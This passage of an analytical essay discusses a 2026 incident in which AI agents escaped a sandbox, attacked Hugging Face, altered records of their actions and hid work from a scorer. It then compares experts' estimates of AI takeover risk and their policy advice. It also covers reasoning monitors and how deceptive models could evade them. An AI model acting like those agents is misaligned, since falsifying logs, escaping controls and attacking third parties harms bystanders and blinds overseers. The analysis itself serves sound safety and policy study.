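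The agents' written reasoning would have been the best warning sign in July, but the monitors were off. The agents tried to alter records of their actions but did not appear to disguise their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest it may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the models may not have learned to treat them as something others might read.

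This may not last. Nolan reported in the article on the wiki that OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra showed a substantial decline in how much its written reasoning reveals about misbehaviour. The plans of a similar swarm of models like Astra would probably be harder to read.

### What the warnings changed

People drew very different conclusions from what happened in July. Amodei changed his mind about the pace of AI. According to Axios, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a genuine loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act". Others wondered whether OpenAI's announcement was a publicity stunt. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* points out that the company had explicitly told the model to pursue advanced hacking. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, both companies put much of the blame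 in their reports on small operational mistakes and impossible tasks.

The innocent and alarming explanations of the incident can both be true. An impossible task and a badly sealed sandbox gave the agents a reason and an opportunity to misbehave, but they still chose to attack a company that had nothing to do with their work. Someone who already thought misalignment was rare could still treat the incident as a configuration error.

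The incident slowed some work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release and moved staff to security and alignment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview that Mowshowitz quotes that it was "a good time to slow down." The pause in training Astra lasted two weeks, while a larger training run for a later model was still on hold in late August. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* that Anthropic also temporarily paused some training. OpenAI released Astra in early September, about six weeks after announcing the breach. It had called the incident a "warning shot" and strengthened its monitoring, but its next flagship model was harder to monitor through its reasoning.

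The new monitoring rules may prove more important than the pauses. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the usual burden of proof. The rule would stop work in the example with the 46 percent estimate, where a committee that wanted proof of misalignment would have carried on.

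The rule covers an individual run, where a needless stop wastes hours. Nobody has adopted a similar rule for a whole generation of models, where stopping needlessly could delay a developer by months and lose it its lead. A flag's reliability also depends on the monitor that raises it. OpenAI offers a related service to its customers, and OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the service can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

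Two members of Congress introduced a bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The bill would help with the third condition but not the second, since a company can have an off switch and see no reason to use it. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The signs from May could matter a great deal in such a case. Lawsuits give companies a reason to act on early warnings, though they may also make staff more nervous about writing those warnings down.

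These responses have limited time to work, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the leading ones. A company can't suspend copies of someone else's model on other people's computers the way it can suspend its own agents.

### Two readings of the same failures

On the hopeful reading, visible failures in fairly weak systems give people time to learn. The July swarm did little lasting damage and left an enormous record. OpenAI used that record to identify four behaviours that had contributed to the incident: cheating for reward, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. It also found that severe unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that fed into the model. Engineers can measure these behaviours and try to reduce them. They are now training models to report when a task is broken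 and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

This is how Barak expects alignment to improve, and it is why Amodei considers today's models so valuable to study. But it requires people to study failures properly. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers look for the causes of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

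But companies don't always learn the broader lesson. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an angry essay, counts at least three warning shots at OpenAI. The first was the extreme flattery of GPT-4o, which the company had trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew one update, but the essay argues that the model kept causing harm. Fixing a particular failure is much easier than changing the training methods and commercial pressures that produced it.

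On a more pessimistic reading, people see only the failures that weak systems can't hide. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* discusses models that escaped their sandboxes mainly to report that they had finished their work. He calls this "seemingly" great news because it showed people that the models could escape. But a model that escaped for another reason might not report it, so the escape could go unnoticed.

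If he is right, a fall in reported incidents could be a bad sign. For example, if agents misbehave 50 times in one year and people notice 80 percent of the cases, the official count is 40. If agents misbehave 100 times the next year but hide it better, so that people notice only 20 percent, the count falls to 20.

Developers can partly check how much misbehaviour they are missing. They can stage misbehaviour and see how much of it their monitors catch. They can also search the same records twice with independent methods and estimate the total number of incidents from the overlap, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. If each search finds 20 incidents and 10 appear on both lists, they have found 30 out of a total of probably about 40, so around 10 remain undiscovered. But the estimate will be too low if some incidents are hard for both methods to find, and a deceptive model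 would try to hide its incidents from both.

The evidence so far better fits the hopeful view that misalignment would be noticed before a catastrophe, at least for the agents involved in the July incident. They were already capable of a serious attack but made almost no effort to hide it from humans. If capability stays ahead of concealment, people should get more warnings, and probably larger ones. Cotra called July's incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier ones, according to Defense One (2026), so another such increase might be hard to survive.

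But the agents did try to hide things from the scorer, because they believed it could give them a failing grade. They had little reason to hide anything from people, since nobody was watching or interfering. OpenAI now reads their reasoning and stops runs that look suspicious. This was necessary, but future agents may come to see human overseers the way these agents saw the scorer, and try to hide things from them too.

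## Stated probabilities of catastrophe and the advice given

An official should be more worried after an alarm if misalignment already seemed likely. Several people behind these proposals have publicly estimated the probability of catastrophe. Researchers often call such an estimate p(doom), short for the probability of doom, but they disagree on what counts as doom. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

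### Who has given a number, and for what

Aschenbrenner describes the risk in words rather than as a probability. He wrote in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 that misaligned superintelligence was probably not the biggest AI risk, but he thought developers were relying far too much on luck.

*Superintelligence Strategy* sounds more pessimistic, calling loss of control "highly likely and the default" if a state runs fully autonomous AI research at full speed. Hendrycks put it more mildly the same month in a podcast episode, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He said the three most cited AI researchers all think people "might lose control" of an intelligence explosion, then discussed what rivals would fear if people kept control.

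Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to certainty. Their 2025 book argues that superintelligence would cause human extinction if anyone built it with anything like today's techniques and understanding. They would presumably be less pessimistic if researchers had a much better theory of alignment.

In July 2023 Amodei told Fortune (2023) that the risk of AI going wrong was "maybe 10% or 20%". By June 2025 his range was 10 to 25 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). That September he gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance of them going "really, really well", as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported. These figures leave no chance of anything in between, so he was probably speaking loosely. He had been asked about AI destroying humanity, but his answer could cover much milder outcomes.

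Kokotajlo's estimates depend on what governments do. In July 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that, under current conditions, AI systems would more likely than not turn against people. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even under Plan A.

His colleague Eli Lifland has made a separate estimate for each of the main plans in *AI 2040*, assuming the United States attempts that plan from early 2029. The next table is based on figures in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a business consultant's guide to the scenario. Plan C+ means domestic regulation and measures such as export controls, without sabotage. The last column gives the range of estimates from five people who worked on *AI 2040*, and the other figures are Lifland's.

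| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: regulate at home | About 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: use part of the lead | About 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
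| D: race | About 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. He also expects many futures without a takeover to go badly in other ways. If misaligned AI doesn't take over, he puts the chance of a great future at 58 percent under Plan A and 40 percent in a race.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, defines a point of no return, after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. In his Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 20 percent chance that the first AIs past this point will want to eliminate people, given companies' present safety efforts. He would put the chance at 50 percent if companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage.

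Alexander adds that even if those AIs don't eliminate humanity, there is a 30 percent chance that something else permanently limits humanity's future, such as a nuclear war or an AI that serves a terrible regime. The total is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30, or 44 percent. His p(doom) is therefore 20 or 44 percent, depending on whether "doom" includes these other outcomes.

Ryan Greenblatt, who later worked on *AI 2040*, made a similar set of estimates in October 2025. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under the most ambitious plan and 75 percent if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort to prevent it.

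The following table sets these views beside each person's advice.

| Who | View of the risk | Condition | Date and source | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aschenbrenner | Misalignment is probably not the biggest AI risk | None stated | June 2024, Situational Awareness | Win the race and use part of the lead for safety |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Loss of control is "highly likely" | Autonomous AI research at full speed | March 2025, Superintelligence Strategy | Deter rivals from building superintelligence alone |
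| Yudkowsky and Soares | Extinction is nearly certain | Superintelligence built with anything like present methods | 2025, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Halt |
| Amodei | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | None stated | September 2025, Axios | Slow down without losing the lead (since September 2026) |
| Greenblatt | 7% to 75% chance of AI takeover | Most to least effort on safety | October 2025, Greenblatt | A verified slowdown, but concentrate effort on more modest plans |
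| Kokotajlo | AIs more likely than not turn on people | Current conditions | July 2026, 80,000 Hours | A verified slowdown of about ten years |
| Lifland | 75% chance of misaligned takeover | A race from 2029 | 2026, Hamamoto | Pause, then seek a deal with China |
| Alexander | 20% chance that AIs want to eliminate humanity | Present safety efforts | Undated, Astral Codex Ten | Helped to rewrite parts of Plan A |

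### Similar numbers, opposite advice

The people closest to certain of catastrophe want a halt, and the one who seems least worried about misalignment wants to win the race. For everyone else, the stated probability is a poor predictor of the advice. In September 2026, the month Amodei first called for slower progress, Axios still put his estimate at 10 to 25 percent. His advice had changed much more than his published estimate because AI was advancing faster and he thought current models had made extra time more useful.

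MIRI's treaty drafters say that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt. Amodei has given a higher probability for a less clearly defined event, but he wants to keep building. He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI can be built safely, and he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't be. The treaty's drafters think inspections and threats could restrain those states, and they doubt that a year or two of work on today's models would make superintelligence safe.

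Elon Musk's estimate of up to 20 percent is also close to Amodei's, but his stated reason for continuing to develop AI is much more fatalistic. After his company released a new model in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely turn out well, but that even if it didn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

Alexander's 20 percent is also close to these figures, yet he helped with a plan to delay superintelligence by about ten years. He thinks that if the United States wanted a pause and opened talks with China, there would be only a 15 percent chance of a well-designed agreement. But he also thinks that giving a very good alignment team plenty of computing power and several years would cut p(doom) by 20 percentage points, compared with rushing a mediocre team. If an agreement made that whole difference, trying for one would reduce the risk by about 3 points on average.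 Even that small a reduction would justify a lot of diplomacy if the alternative is human extinction.

Kokotajlo and MIRI both expect disaster on the present course, and they differ mainly about treaties. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he might switch to something like a full shutdown if he were convinced that agreements could last for decades. If a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting the Chinese Communist Party not to take over the world, he would want something faster. He could make either change without revising his estimate of how likely misalignment is.

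Hendrycks and his colleagues would still want deterrence if they thought losing control of a superintelligence was much less likely, because they also fear one that its owner does control.

In 2025, Greenblatt recommended putting most effort into plans that depend more on company staff and leaders, even though they aren't the safest. The safest plan requires large international agreements, and the political will for those doesn't yet exist. A government and a safety researcher could therefore accept the same probabilities but have different priorities, since only the government can negotiate a treaty.

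People who assign very different probabilities to catastrophe can also support similar policies. Amodei's proposals, which combine domestic regulation with export controls, are closest to Plan C+. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks very small, while Lifland gives Plan C+ a 55 percent chance of ending in a misaligned takeover. Yet Lifland's group would fall back on a similar plan if talks with China failed.

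How much people think a delay would reduce the risk explains their advice better than their stated probability of catastrophe does. Lifland's estimate of the risk is 47 percentage points lower under Plan A than in a race, so he would give up a great deal to get a long delay. Yudkowsky and Soares expect little benefit from a few more years of building and studying stronger models, so they want development to stop.

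But Lifland's plans differ in more than time. In his table, Plan C takes only about a month longer than a race, yet the risk falls from 75 to 60 percent. The extra month could hardly account for that drop alone. Plan C also puts more resources into safety, while his definition of a race requires as little as 1 percent. This supports Amodei's view that care matters, though nothing in Lifland's table suggests that care alone would make the risk small.

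### The decision to build, with two people's numbers

The rule used earlier to examine *The Manhattan Trap* gives a way to compare Amodei and Kokotajlo. A government should build superintelligence if

p < r × [q + (1 − q) × d]

As before, p is the chance that the government loses control of its own systems, q is the chance that its rival loses control of its own, r is the chance that the rival builds if the government holds back, and d is how bad domination is relative to extinction. Neither man has given most of these values, so nearly all the numbers below are guesses.

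| Value | Amodei | Kokotajlo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | 25% (assumed; his 2025 figure, which covers more than loss of control) | 60% (assumed; he says "more likely than not") |
| q | 40% (assumed; he thinks Chinese projects are less careful) | 60% (assumed; the same as p) |
| d | 0.5 (assumed) | 0.5 (assumed) |
| Build if r is above | 36% | 75% |

With Kokotajlo's numbers, the part in brackets is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80, so the threshold is 0.60 ÷ 0.80, or 75 percent. Under the rule, both men should favor building if China had a 90 percent chance of building regardless of what the United States did, and both should favor holding back if a verified agreement cut that chance to 20 percent. Although one value of p is more than twice the other, they would disagree only if the chance was between 36 and 75 percent.

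This fits what they say better than their p(doom) figures do. Both would support a verifiable deal with China but think one is unlikely. Kokotajlo also expects American restraint to slow China, so in his view it would lower r.

The result also depends on d, how bad Chinese domination would be relative to extinction. If China had a 50 percent chance of building, Amodei's assumed values would favour building, since 0.25 is less than 0.35. If he thought Chinese domination was only a tenth as bad as extinction, the right-hand side would fall to 0.23 and he should hold back. An argument that seems to be about alignment may therefore depend mainly on how bad it would be to live under Chinese domination.

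The rule omits the option both men prefer, to build later and more carefully. It also omits the benefits of AI, which Amodei gives as one reason for not stopping. Those benefits would make building more attractive at any level of risk.

### A survey of AI researchers

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent, but the mean was 14.4 percent because some answers were much higher. Most estimates from people working on proposals to race or slow down are higher than both figures, and many of these people chose this work because they were worried. The survey is also old, and AI agents have become much more capable since.

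Officials using the survey would have to choose between the median and the mean. If they used the same number for p and q and set d at 0.5, then with the median they should hold back only if they were more than about 90 percent sure that the rival would too. With the mean, the threshold would be 75 percent. Many treaties would meet the lower threshold but not the higher one.

### Risks that depend on what people do

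Amodei objects to treating the risk as fixed, because people can change the odds. In his November essay, he compares that view to rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice".

This is a good objection to quoting a single unconditional number, and Lifland's separate estimates largely avoid it. But an overall p(doom) has to include a forecast of what people will do. Suppose the probability of each plan in Lifland's table is the midpoint of the five forecasters' range. Leaving aside other outcomes, the average risk of a misaligned takeover is then about 61 percent. If 20 percentage points of probability moved from a race to Plan A, the average would fall to about 50 percent, even though alignment would be no easier.

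Axios quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that the "underlying risk is actually pretty high", but he is optimistic because he argues that humanity becomes more likely to rally against a catastrophe as the risk rises. His optimism therefore depends on other people being alarmed. An official who heard only that he was optimistic might see no need to act, which would remove one of the reasons for his optimism.

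Amodei's 25 percent estimate is difficult to interpret for the same reason. If he assumes that governments will regulate AI, the risk without regulation must be higher. If he assumes they won't, his proposed law might lower the risk a lot. A government choosing a policy would learn more from two estimates, one with the law and one without it.

Estimates also change quickly. Liam Robins put his p(doom) at 3.38 percent in 2025 and had raised it to 17.42 percent about a year later, as he explained in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026). The decimals may be partly a joke. A government can't design a ten-year treaty around an estimate that might increase fivefold in a year, even though people should change their minds when the evidence changes.

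Most of these numbers are estimates made without a model. Alexander calls one of his a "hand-wavey attempt to multiply some of the others". He also suspects that he is more optimistic than many specialists because he doesn't understand alignment techniques well enough to see their flaws. The AI researcher Yann LeCun says any guess about p(doom) is wild, but he still thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

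The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises, which are useful for studying politics but aren't a better source of probabilities. In one, AI systems at several companies warned that they probably couldn't align their successors and recommended a pause, but the chief executives told them to go faster. The exercises can't show how often that warning would be right, because the person playing the AI systems decides whether those systems are aligned.

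Money also affects how people receive these estimates. When Evan Hubinger said publicly in September 2026 that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, some people called it fear marketing. The company was weeks away from going public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Influential researchers had given similar warnings for years. One of them, Geoffrey Hinton, puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent.
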